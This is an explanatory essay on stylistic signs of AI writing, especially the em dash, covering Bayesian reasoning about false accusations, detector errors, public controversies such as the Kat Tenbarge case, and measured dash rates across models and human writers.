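# Stylistic signs of AI writing and the cost of false attribution

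## What a sign of AI writing can and cannot prove

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many readers have come to look for tells, which are features of a text that they take as signs that AI wrote it. Em dashes, the word "delve" and lists of three are among the best known. Teachers, editors and book reviewers judge work by tells and are sometimes wrong. False attribution means crediting a text to the wrong kind of author, which here mostly means crediting a person's work to a machine. How often that happens depends partly on facts that readers cannot find in the text.

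*The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already* (Miranda, 2026) gives a mild example. For about a year, people had been telling Miranda, a researcher who likes em dashes, that his writing sounded like AI and that he should use fewer of them. He says he took the habit from William Zinsser's handbook *On Writing Well*, which he bought years before ChatGPT existed. He grants that chatbots overuse em dashes, but complains that his readers ignored his earlier writing. A sudden increase in dashes from someone who had never used them might justify some suspicion, but his habit was long-standing.

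### Why chatbots have a recognisable style

The suspicion has some basis. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Training on prediction alone produces a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives, so it treats an instruction as more text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small model.

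Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and responses. Then human raters compare answers and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the raters picked. The raters need not resemble the eventual readers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow pool of raters among the limitations of a standard version of the method.

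Post-training also changes the prose. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models passages of about 500 words from thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with what the human writers had written next. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. Base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the post-trained versions did. Those models are old now, but *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports both patterns in nearly every combination of model and type of writing it covers.

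For *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the same human-written passages. They then ran the continuations through detectors, software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it. One detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained output and 9.2% of the base output, although a machine had written all of it. The recognisable style is mostly that of an assistant, so a text without it may still come from a machine.

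Human ratings are a plausible source of that style. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed people pairs of research abstracts that differed mainly in how many words overused by a Llama model they contained. People chose the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time. So slight a preference would be hard to notice in a handful of ratings, but post-training combines a great many. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on these choices, so the effect on a model's style is an inference. Post-training can also reduce a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a base version of Llama 3.1 produced a few em dashes and the post-trained version produced none.

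### Generated or assisted

"You used AI" can mean that a model composed the text, which makes it AI-generated, or that a person wrote it and a model then corrected, translated or partly rewrote it, which makes it AI-assisted. Plenty of work falls between the two, as Schnell points out in *Who Wrote This?* (2026): one writer accepts a machine's outline and writes every sentence, while another supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rewrites each paragraph.

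Style is a poor guide to whether a model wrote a text or only edited it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human drafts with versions that models had edited. Even when the models edited minimally, they increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People who revised drafts themselves typically changed the use of any one part of speech by less than 5%. So a student who asks a chatbot to tidy her grammar may hand in an essay with the same signs of AI writing as a classmate whose essay was written entirely by a chatbot.

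Detectors make more mistakes when they are also used to identify partial AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a test of two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT, so every flag was a mistake. Both detectors made few mistakes when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Their error rates rose when "mixed" counted too, and one detector's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also lowered the confidence required for a flag.

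### What one sign is worth

A reader who relies on a sign of AI writing can mistake a person's text for AI writing, which is a false positive, or mistake an AI-written text for a person's, which is a false negative.

Two quantities determine how much a sign of AI writing should change anyone's mind about a text. The base rate is the share of texts in a group that are AI-written. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears in AI-written texts than in human-written ones. A ratio of 1 means the sign is equally common in both, so it is no evidence either way. Forensic linguists use the same kind of ratio to assess disputed authorship. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) define it as the probability of the evidence if the prosecution is right, divided by its probability if the defence is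 right. They work with the logarithm of this ratio.

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of AI authorship before the reader sees a sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, 100 are AI-written, and a sign appears in 60% of those and 20% of the rest.

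| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Human-written | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All essays | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The sign appears in 60% of the AI essays and 20% of the human ones, so it is evidence of AI writing, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The prior odds that an essay is by AI are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 raises them to 1 to 3. The counts give the same odds, since 60 of the 240 essays with the sign are by AI and 180 are by people. A teacher who accused every student whose essay had the sign would be wrong three times in four, and would still miss 40 of the 100 AI essays.

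The sign appears in 60% of AI essays, but only 25% of the essays with the sign are AI-written. That 25% depends on the share of all essays that are AI-written. If half were, the sign would appear in 300 AI essays and 100 human ones, and 75% of accusations based on it would be correct. Schnell does the same calculation for a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% are correct when half are.

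If AI writes one essay in ten, a teacher who wants to be 95% sure that an essay is AI-written needs posterior odds of 19 to 1. That requires a sign with a likelihood ratio of 171, meaning it is 171 times as common in AI essays as in human ones. A sign that appears in 60% of AI essays would have to appear in only about one human essay in 285. Certainty would require a text that no person could have written, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" to make about ordinary prose.

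Miranda's complaint fits the same formula. The 20% in the example is an average over all human writers, and an individual's rate may differ. If a student has always used the sign in 60% of her essays, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sign is not evidence either way. The ratio is 30 for a student who used it in 2% of his earlier essays, and with the same prior odds, the probability that AI wrote an essay containing the sign is 77%. A reader needs the writer's earlier work to make that comparison, and may have none when judging a stranger's post.

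### Why several signs do not simply multiply

Accusers often point to several signs together, such as dashes, vocabulary and triads. Multiplying the ratios for these signs is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that within each group an essay with one sign is no more likely to have the others. Suppose three signs each appear in 60% of AI essays and 20% of human ones. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Among the 1,000 essays, all three would appear together in about 22 AI essays and 7 human ones, so about three in four of the people accused would be guilty.

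Now suppose that all three signs come from a formal register, the variety of language people use for reports and term papers, and that anyone who writes in it produces all three. 20% of the human essays and 60% of the AI essays are formal. Every essay with one sign then has the other two, so checking for all three again flags 60 AI essays and 180 human ones. The combined ratio is still 3, and three in four of the accused are innocent. Real signs presumably fall between these extremes.

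Signs of AI writing are likely to overlap because grammatical features cluster by register. The linguist Douglas Biber showed this in 1988 by measuring 67 features across 23 spoken and written genres, in work that *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) summarises. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one such cluster in the output of GPT-3.5, with many nouns, nominalizations and adjectives and few pronouns and adverbs. In one of their analyses, ChatGPT's texts, including its essays, were closer to human Wikipedia entries than to human student essays. Another analysis still separated the human texts from ChatGPT's, so register does not explain every difference. But a person who writes like an encyclopedia will show several of these signs at once.

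Repetition inflates evidence in a similar way. Barlow and colleagues studied LambdaG, a method that tests whether two texts share an author by adding up the evidence from each word as though it were independent. On its logarithmic scale, a score of 4 should mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more likely if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did, but many raw scores lay between 50 and 100. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repetition is the cause, since a habit that a writer has already shown is likely to recur. By that reasoning, the tenth em dash in an essay is much weaker evidence than the first.

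Detectors' errors are sometimes independent, and researchers can test for this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of two detectors on 1.77 million web pages where any flag was a false positive. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Their failures to flag AI text, however, were not independent.

### Resemblance, origin and rules

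An accusation of AI writing tends to combine three questions: whether the text resembles AI output, whether AI produced it, and whether its author broke a rule. A stylistic sign bears directly on the first. Inferring that AI produced the text also requires a base rate and a likelihood ratio, and Schnell adds that a claim about what a particular person did needs its own evidence. Answering the third question also requires knowing the rule, which the text doesn't contain.

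Proof that an author used AI may not show that they broke a rule, because academic conferences have different rules. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of several AI conferences. NeurIPS lets authors use grammar help without mentioning it, but ICLR requires them to declare any use of an LLM, so undeclared grammar corrections made with an LLM would break only ICLR's rules.

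Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also describe two peer reviewers. The first forms an opinion, writes the review and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The second pastes a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which breaks the rules, but then writes every word of the review personally. Anyone who judges by style will suspect the first reviewer instead of the second.

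A one-word verdict of "AI" or "human" would not accurately describe Schnell's own paper. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for it and generated portions of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections. Readers know this because he disclosed it in the paper. When people dispute how a text was written or whether it followed the rules, drafts, notes and a conversation with the author about the argument can provide evidence that the finished prose lacks.

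### Why a sign can work on thousands of texts and fail on one

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) analysed about 1.19 million papers. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Even if every LLM-assisted abstract contained the word, at least 25% of abstracts would have to be LLM-assisted to produce that gap. Using a larger set of words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers were LLM-assisted.

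The figures imply that "these" appears in about 58% of abstracts with LLM involvement and 33% of the others, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.8. Finding the word in a single abstract raises the probability of LLM involvement from 68% to 79%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 57%, so neither result would justify an accusation.

An abstract written without AI may easily contain the word "these" or lack it. Averaging over 10,000 abstracts typically reduces chance variation in the share that contain it to about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain a gap of 17 points. "These" is therefore a population-level marker. Its frequency shows that AI use has spread through a body of texts, but not which texts were affected. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an early study of peer reviews, estimated the AI-modified share of the whole collection instead of classifying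 individual reviews, because detectors gave unstable results.

Population estimates are also uncertain, because nobody can observe how often these words would appear today if LLMs did not exist. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 carry a trace of LLM use. Other assumptions about that word frequency raise the estimate to as much as 80%, and it stays at or above 36% across all their checks. They call their result "a property of the population rather than a verdict on any one paper".

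High base rates also make guessing look like skill. If 89% of biomedical papers show LLM involvement, someone who accuses a paper at random will usually be right that a model had some part in it, whether or not the paper has any stylistic signs of AI writing.

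## How the em dash came to be read as a sign of AI

The em dash (—) is a horizontal line about as wide as a capital M. Writers use it in place of commas, colons or parentheses. It is longer than the hyphen, which joins words, and the en dash, which usually goes between numbers. The idea that it reveals AI writing spread from a few Reddit posts to the press between October 2024 and June 2025.

### From Reddit to the "ChatGPT hyphen"

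Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Em Dash*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates one of the earliest posts on the subject to 2 October 2024. A Reddit user asked whether anyone else had noticed how often ChatGPT used em dashes, and added that the mark was "usually a dead giveaway" because keyboards don't have it. In November another Reddit user found that ChatGPT struggled to avoid the mark even when told to. Embedded, a Substack newsletter, traces the belief to a complaint that same month on OpenAI's developer forum. The person who posted it was trying to get ChatGPT to stop using dashes, not to identify AI writing, and complained that it would agree to stop and "then do it immediately again".

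The idea that em dashes are a sign of AI writing had reached LinkedIn by January 2025, when a user named Isabella Williamson put dashes between the words of a post and told readers that the long dashes they kept seeing were ChatGPT's work. On 11 February the author Paul Skallas wrote on X that the em dash was "a shortcut for detecting" AI writing, though he allowed that a person might use it "maybe once or twice". The Daily Dot's *‘I use like 30 em dashes a day’* reports that his post had 3.7 million views and 11,000 likes. Many writers objected. One user joked that the claim was terrible news for anyone with an unhealthy attachment to the em dash, and got 99,000 likes, so the em dash's defenders may have publicised the idea as much as Skallas did.

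People who did not know what the em dash was called nicknamed it the "ChatGPT hyphen." In March 2025 LuxeGen, an Instagram page offering fashion and life advice to young women, posted a video mocking a rebrand by the fast-fashion company PrettyLittleThing. 99% Invisible's podcast episode *The Em Dash* plays part of the video. The speaker says the most-liked comment on the rebrand accused the company of letting ChatGPT write it. She explains that the "ChatGPT hyphen" is a longer hyphen and advises viewers to take it out.

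Journalists took up the subject that spring. Every's *What the Em Dash Says About AI-assisted Writing* (2025) describes a May editorial meeting where the staff wondered whether to avoid the mark in case it made their work sound like AI. Lee's Bloomberg Opinion column, *Is This a ChatGPT Hyphen* (2025), discusses the nickname. In June, Salon reported second- and third-hand stories of professors accusing students over em dashes, but noted that nobody had yet come forward with a first-hand account of a false accusation.

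### Why the rule caught on

Looking for em dashes is much easier than checking for other signs of AI because it doesn't require reading the text. Plagiarism Today's *Em Dashes, Hyphens and Spotting AI Writing* asked six chatbots for an article about a lawsuit. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek each used eight or nine em dashes, Claude used two, and Gemini and Meta AI used none. Several articles also contained factual errors. ChatGPT confused the lawsuit with one from 2017, and DeepSeek reported a settlement in a case that was only days old. Plagiarism Today considered these errors far more telling than the dashes, but a reader would have to know the case and read closely to spot them.

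Creative Bloq's *How the em dash got caught in the crossfire* complains that people now treat the mark like the six-fingered hands in AI pictures. An extra finger is strong evidence because very few real hands have one. People have used em dashes for centuries, so a dash is much weaker evidence unless, for some reason, people today would not produce one. The keyboard argument seems to provide that reason. If nobody could type an em dash, almost no human text would contain one, so the likelihood ratio would be enormous and a single dash would be nearly conclusive evidence of AI.

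### Can people type an em dash?

Standard keyboards do lack an em dash key. But people have several other ways to produce the mark:

| Where | How a person produces an em dash |
|---|---|
| Windows | Hold Alt and type 0151 on the number pad |
| Mac | Press Option, Shift and the hyphen key together |
| Microsoft Word | Type two hyphens between words, and autocorrect replaces them |
| iPhones and many Android phones | Hold down the hyphen key and choose the longer dash |
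| WordPress | Type three hyphens, and the software replaces them on the published page |

Software can also change punctuation automatically, so readers may see a character the writer didn't type. In *AI slop and the em dash*, Mann says that when he types a hyphen, WordPress displays an en dash, and that it also curls his quotation marks.

An em dash in a magazine article may have been added by an editor. Typists traditionally used two hyphens for a dash, and the typesetter replaced them with the proper mark. Copy editors still adjust punctuation to a house style, and the Associated Press, Chicago and APA style guides all have rules for em dashes.

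The keyboard argument is right that an em dash can take extra effort to type. disassociated's *Move over Oxford commas, em dashes a tell tale sign of AI*, a blog post, describes a writing app that requires three hyphens between two colons. The Daily Dot quotes an X user who can never remember the shortcut and keeps searching for the mark to copy and paste it. Many people will settle for a hyphen, especially in a quick comment, so an em dash there is probably better evidence of AI than one in a magazine. It is weaker evidence in an essay typed in Word, where autocorrect inserts it. Students may also have learned the mark for an exam. Bello, in *AI Cheating*, points out that the companies behind the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests, had made students learn the em dash before people began accusing them of cheating for using it.

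During an argument on Reddit in the summer of 2025, a user accused Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, Oregon, of writing his newsletter with ChatGPT. As evidence, the user cited Vance's "extra long em dashes that are not possible to replicate on a normal keyboard". Vance runs Stumptown Savings, a website with a weekly newsletter about local grocery deals. He spends 40 hours a week on it and visits the stores in person to check prices.

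Vance told 99% Invisible that he had not used AI and simply liked em dashes. He uses them to separate products from prices, as in an entry for canned tuna that ends "select varieties—two for six". Much of the newsletter consists of such entries, so readers have very little prose to judge. The podcast accepts Vance's denial without describing any drafts that would confirm it. But the accuser's claim about keyboards was false regardless of who wrote the newsletter, and without that claim the dashes show only that the author likes them.

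### An old mark with old critics

Complaints about the em dash are much older than chatbots. According to 99% Invisible, Shakespeare's First Folio used dashes where characters break off or lose their train of thought, and Laurence Sterne filled *Tristram Shandy* (1759) with them to imitate a rambling speaker. Jonathan Swift mocked writers who overused them, and a reviewer of Lord Byron complained of at least a dozen on every page. Dashes became more common in the 19th century. *Moby-Dick* has one every 129 words and *Jane Eyre* one every 90. Emily Dickinson used thousands in her poems, but the editors of her first collection, published in 1890 after her death, kept only 52 of 1,151. In 2011, according to Salon, the standards editor of *The New York Times* rebuked the paper's writers for using 16 dashes on one day's front page.

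### What readers had correctly noticed

The best case for the rule is that it began with an accurate observation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke told 99% Invisible that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, did not use many em dashes, but that by July 2024 the models used a lot of them. The people who posted about it on Reddit about three months later had noticed a real change without any special knowledge of how the models worked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later agreed that ChatGPT used too many. In a small test by Plagiarism Today, ChatGPT wrote about a lawsuit and used an em dash every 72 words, a higher rate than Charlotte Brontë's in *Jane Eyre*.

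Wikipedia's volunteer editors developed a more careful version of the rule. Their guidance, which FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes, compares LLM output with nonprofessional writing of the same genre. It tells editors to look for dashes where a person would more likely use a comma, parentheses or a colon, and says the sign works best in combination with others. It also warns that signs based on punctuation may not apply outside Wikipedia. These conditions might fit a heavily dashed paragraph that a newcomer adds to an encyclopedia article, but they don't fit a grocery newsletter by a journalist who likes dashes.

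The popular version of the rule left out these conditions. Skallas had allowed people one or two dashes, but later accusers sometimes treated a single dash as enough. The rule also became less effective at identifying AI text. Anyone could replace the dashes with hyphens in seconds, and by late 2025 OpenAI had made ChatGPT better at leaving them out on request. TechRadar's *The days of the em dash being a ChatGPT giveaway are over* argues that regular users now know how to get text without em dashes.

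### Nike and Kat Tenbarge

On 17 May 2026 Nike posted a tribute on X to the tennis player Jannik Sinner that ended with "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." A viral post accused the company of using a "GPT AI-ism", and many others joined in. Creative Bloq and Drucker's *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (2026) both attribute the reaction to the dash.

The post contained only one em dash, but other features might also have aroused suspicion. Many readers also associate chatbots with lists of three and with sentences that say something "isn't just" one thing but another. But all of these are common in advertising, and a copywriter looking for a pun on "history" could easily have written the whole post. Neither article has evidence of how Nike wrote it, so the accusation remains unproven.

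Around the start of August 2026, Jack Osbourne, the son of the singer Ozzy Osbourne, said on Instagram that AI had written a *Rolling Stone* article about the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate. The article was by Kat Tenbarge, an independent journalist, who was able to show how she had worked. Vaz (2026), in *Independent journalist wakes up to find Ozzy Osbourne’s son accused her*, reports that Osbourne suspected AI because of "whatever they're called, like the big hyphens". He ran the text through a detector, which returned a score of 91%, and declared that *Rolling Stone* had been "outed". The accusation had more than 387,000 views within two days.

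Tenbarge replied with a video showing the article's version history in Google Docs, which saves earlier drafts as the writer works. The early versions contained subheadings, under which she added information over about an hour. In later ones, she reworded sentences and moved material around. She said she wrote the final version over an afternoon. Serano adds in *On em-dashes and “AI detectors”* that Tenbarge cited a statement by OpenAI that AI writing detectors do not work.

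Tenbarge's version history is direct evidence of how the article developed, while Osbourne had only a punctuation mark and a software score, both based on the finished text. A version history isn't conclusive proof, because someone could type out a chatbot's text by hand and make changes along the way. But Tenbarge would have had to fake an afternoon of revisions before anyone had accused her.

Serano, a writer who knew and respected Tenbarge's work, doubts that Osbourne cared about AI. She suspects he either sympathised with the Tates or wanted attention from their fans. She has no direct evidence for either motive, but the rule would help someone who wanted to discredit an article, since they could attack the author without disputing the facts. Serano expects her own opponents to try the same thing and says she saves every draft so she can prove them wrong.

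## How often machines and people use em dashes

An em dash is evidence of AI writing only if machines use it more often than people do. Several researchers and programmers have counted em dashes and found that the rates vary so much between models, and between human writers, that a dash can be evidence of a machine in one setting and of a person in another.

### Twelve models and eight essays

The most detailed comparison is in *The Last Fingerprint*, for which the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg tested twelve post-trained models from five companies in February and March 2026. Each model received the prompt "Write a 1000-word essay about" followed by an everyday topic, usually for ten topics. Freeburg then repeated the prompts with an added instruction to write flowing prose without headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. For comparison, Freeburg counted the dashes in eight published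 essays by people, about 57,000 words in all. Some of the results, in em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Writer | Plain prompt | Told to write unformatted prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
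| Human essays (mean) | 3.23 | not applicable |

Em dash rates in the human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. The highest human rate exceeded that of every model, and the average essayist used em dashes more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

The human figures are the weakest part of the comparison because they come from only eight essays, all professional literary criticism, journalism or technical writing, averaging about 7,000 words. The mean might be quite different for students writing a page or two on a set topic. The lower machine rates are also uncertain, because GPT-5.4's rate of 1.43 per 1,000 words comes from about 14 dashes in ten essays. In another run with the plain prompt, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.75 and DeepSeek V3's was 8.66. Length also affects the rate, and GPT-4.1's rose to 14.03 when Freeburg asked for 5,000 words instead of 1,000.

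Adding two sentences to the prompt, neither of which mentioned dashes, cut Claude Opus 4.6's em dash rate by 98% (right-hand column). A reader who sees only the finished essay can't tell whether the prompt contained such an instruction, which is a problem for anyone who judges by dashes.

### Counts from other models

In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers asked 27 models available through Amazon's cloud service for five conversational paragraphs of about 100 words each. Claude models from version 4.5 onwards used 10 to 13 em dashes per 1,000 words. Eight Llama models used none in their 40 paragraphs. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, used nearly 22 per 1,000 words, although its predecessor, Palmyra X4, used none. Each model wrote only about 500 words, so a single dash changes its rate by 2 per 1,000 and only large differences mean much.

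Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* tested 17 models, including some newer ones, on LinkedIn, Reddit and blog posts. GPT-5.5 used dashes at about 40% of GPT-4.1's rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 at about two thirds of GPT-4.1's rate. Keleher doesn't say whether the rates are percentages of words or of characters, so they can't be compared with the rates in the human essays. Like Freeburg's results, they show that OpenAI's models have used fewer dashes since GPT-4.1, though the decline is smaller than the sevenfold drop to GPT-5.4.

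Models also differ in which dash they use and whether they put spaces around it. In Keleher's test, all 62 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's em dashes had spaces around them, while DeepSeek's chat model and Mistral Large never spaced theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick used only the shorter en dash, with spaces, which a reader looking for em dashes would miss.

Habits can also change between models from the same company. The programmer lalitm noticed in *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* that Claude Opus 5 typed double hyphens in code comments where Claude Fable had used em dashes. However, code comments are a poor guide to essays, and neither Chambers nor Keleher tested those two models.

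### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has both raised and lowered how often ChatGPT uses em dashes. The podcaster Theo Von asked Sam Altman why ChatGPT used them so much. In the clip that 99% Invisible plays, Altman answers that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many.

Getting rid of em dashes proved harder. ChatGPT lets users save custom instructions, standing preferences meant to apply to every conversation. On 12 November 2025 OpenAI released a new model, which *GPT‑5.1* (2025) advertised as better at following instructions. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes used em dashes after users told it not to, and said that instructions would now "stick". Altman announced the same improvement on X and called it a "small-but-happy win", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves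 a New Level of Intelligence*. GPT-5 had often ignored an Android Authority reviewer's rule against em dashes in proofreading, but GPT-5.1 followed it.

The heise online article *Sam Altman* quotes an OpenAI post saying that ChatGPT was better at avoiding em dashes "provided you explicitly instruct it to do so". Anyone who left the settings alone would still get them, so for a while the absence of em dashes may have shown little more than that a user had changed the settings.

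By the following March, GPT-5.4 used few em dashes even without being told to avoid them. When Freeburg told models not to use em dashes, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words, more than the average human essayist.

### Where the habit came from

Freeburg attributes LLMs' use of em dashes to markdown, a notation that uses ordinary keyboard characters to mark headings, lists and bold text. Markdown is common in software documentation and programming forums, and in the text that LLMs learn from. Its writers start list items with hyphens and separate sections with rows of them. Freeburg theorizes that models learn to treat dashes in general as boundaries between ideas. When a model has to write plain prose, it can't use headings and bullets, but it can still use em dashes because they are also normal punctuation.

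The experiment only partly supports this theory. The instruction against formatting removed nearly all the markdown from every model's essays, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their dashes. But a model that used dashes for some other reason would have kept them too, since the instruction didn't prohibit them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped almost all of theirs, which the theory doesn't predict. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test, because any rate of dash use can be explained by saying that post-training amplified or suppressed the habit.

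In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects that the dashes come from old books in the training data. GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5. Between the two models, AI companies began scanning printed books to get more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. He reasons that these books were older, on average, than the pirated ones that companies had used before, and a study of English punctuation found that dashes were most common around 1860.

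Em dashes weren't common enough in older books to explain how often models use them. According to the figures Goedecke quotes, there were about 3.5 per 1,000 words at the peak and 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. A model that punctuated like the average text of 1860 would use a third as many as GPT-4.1. Some novels come close to GPT-4.1's rate. Counts from 99% Invisible work out at about 11 per 1,000 words for *Jane Eyre* and 8 for *Moby-Dick*, but only 4.5 for *Oliver Twist*. Goedecke calls his theory largely speculation and wonders why, if models learned their punctuation from such books, their prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*.

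Altman attributes the dashes to post-training, and he was in a position to know. His explanation also fits the differences between models better than either rival explanation. Companies train on broadly similar text, yet their models' rates range from zero to more than ten dashes per 1,000 words, and one Writer product went from none to the highest rate in Chambers's test between two versions. Altman doesn't explain why users liked dashes. One theory was that OpenAI's raters in Kenya and Nigeria preferred them because they are common in African English, but Goedecke checked a collection of Nigerian English and found dashes at less than a tenth of the usual rate. He thinks raters may simply have found dashes conversational, but doesn't know how anyone could prove it.

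Goedecke argues that predicting text one piece at a time doesn't explain why models overuse em dashes. The em dash is short and lets a sentence continue in any direction, but other punctuation is just as short and flexible, and GPT-3.5 also predicted text this way without overusing dashes.

In Freeburg's comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version wrote none in 9,241. At the base version's rate, the post-trained version would have written 4 or 5. If the dashes were independent, it would have written none by chance about once in 90 tries. Post-training therefore probably removed a slight tendency to use em dashes from this model, unless all four came from one unusual essay.

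The comparison supports little beyond that. The base version's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is less than a sixth of the human essayists' average, so it hardly suggests that training data makes a model use many dashes. It also doesn't show that the four dashes came from markdown. Freeburg made the comparison only for a Llama model, whose post-trained version uses no dashes, so it could not show post-training increasing dash use. All three causes may have contributed, but there is direct evidence only for OpenAI's decision to give users more of what they liked.

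### One dash in a 500-word essay

Suppose a teacher finds an em dash in a 500-word essay. The simplest way to estimate what it is worth is to treat dashes as Poisson events, meaning that they turn up independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a writer averages λ dashes per 500 words, then:

probability of at least one dash = 1 − e^(−λ)

Freeburg's mean rates give these results:

| Writer | Expected dashes (λ) | Chance of at least one | Likelihood ratio against the human mean |
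|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.31 | 99.5% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 51.1% | 0.64 |
| Human essayist | 1.62 | 80.1% | 1 |

Almost all of GPT-4.1's essays contain an em dash, but so do most of the human ones. If GPT-4.1 had written one essay in ten and people the rest, finding a dash in an essay would raise the probability that AI wrote it from 10% to 12%. If GPT-5.4 had written the machine essays instead, a dash would lower the probability to just under 7%, because the newer model is less likely than a person to use one.

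Counting em dashes is more informative than checking for one. An essay with exactly one dash is about twelve times as likely to come from the average human essayist as from GPT-4.1, the model that made the dash notorious, so accusers are wrong to treat a lone dash as proof that the model wrote it. An essay with eight dashes is about 340 times as likely to come from GPT-4.1 as from the average human essayist. But for the essayist who used 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words, eight in 500 words would be routine, and the likelihood ratio drops to 0.57, which slightly favours human authorship.

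The choice of human writing for comparison can even reverse the result. Brewster (2026) analysed 1,276 essays from 143 top publications on the newsletter platform Substack, and found about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT. Against that rate, finding at least one em dash in 500 words has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for GPT-4.1 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence for the newer model instead of evidence against it. By early 2026 the Substack average was nearly five per 1,000 words, but using that as the human rate would count AI-assisted essays as human.

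The Poisson calculation also assumes that all writers use dashes at the same rate. If half used 0.33 per 1,000 words and the other half used 6.13, the mean would still be 3.23, but the share of their 500-word essays containing a dash would fall from 80% to 55%. The ratios would rise to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and 0.92 for GPT-5.4, both still far too low to justify an accusation.

The prompt has a larger effect than any of this. Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio of 1.24 with the plain prompt and 0.11 when told to write unformatted prose. With the second prompt, a dash would be fairly good evidence that Claude had not written the essay.

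### Medical preprints

The evidence from em dashes is clearer in large collections of similar texts. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, on the medical server medRxiv. He checked whether each paper's Discussion section, where authors interpret their results, contained at least one em dash. He used medRxiv because its files keep em dashes, whereas PubMed replaces most typographic punctuation and his first searches there found none. He registered his analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a method afterwards that flattered the results.

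Among 69,632 preprints posted from 2020 to 2025, the share with a dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it. The yearly figures show that the rise came late:

| Year | Preprints | Share with an em dash in the Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,061 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 11,367 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 9,681 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 10,281 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 12,097 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 14,145 | 20.3% |

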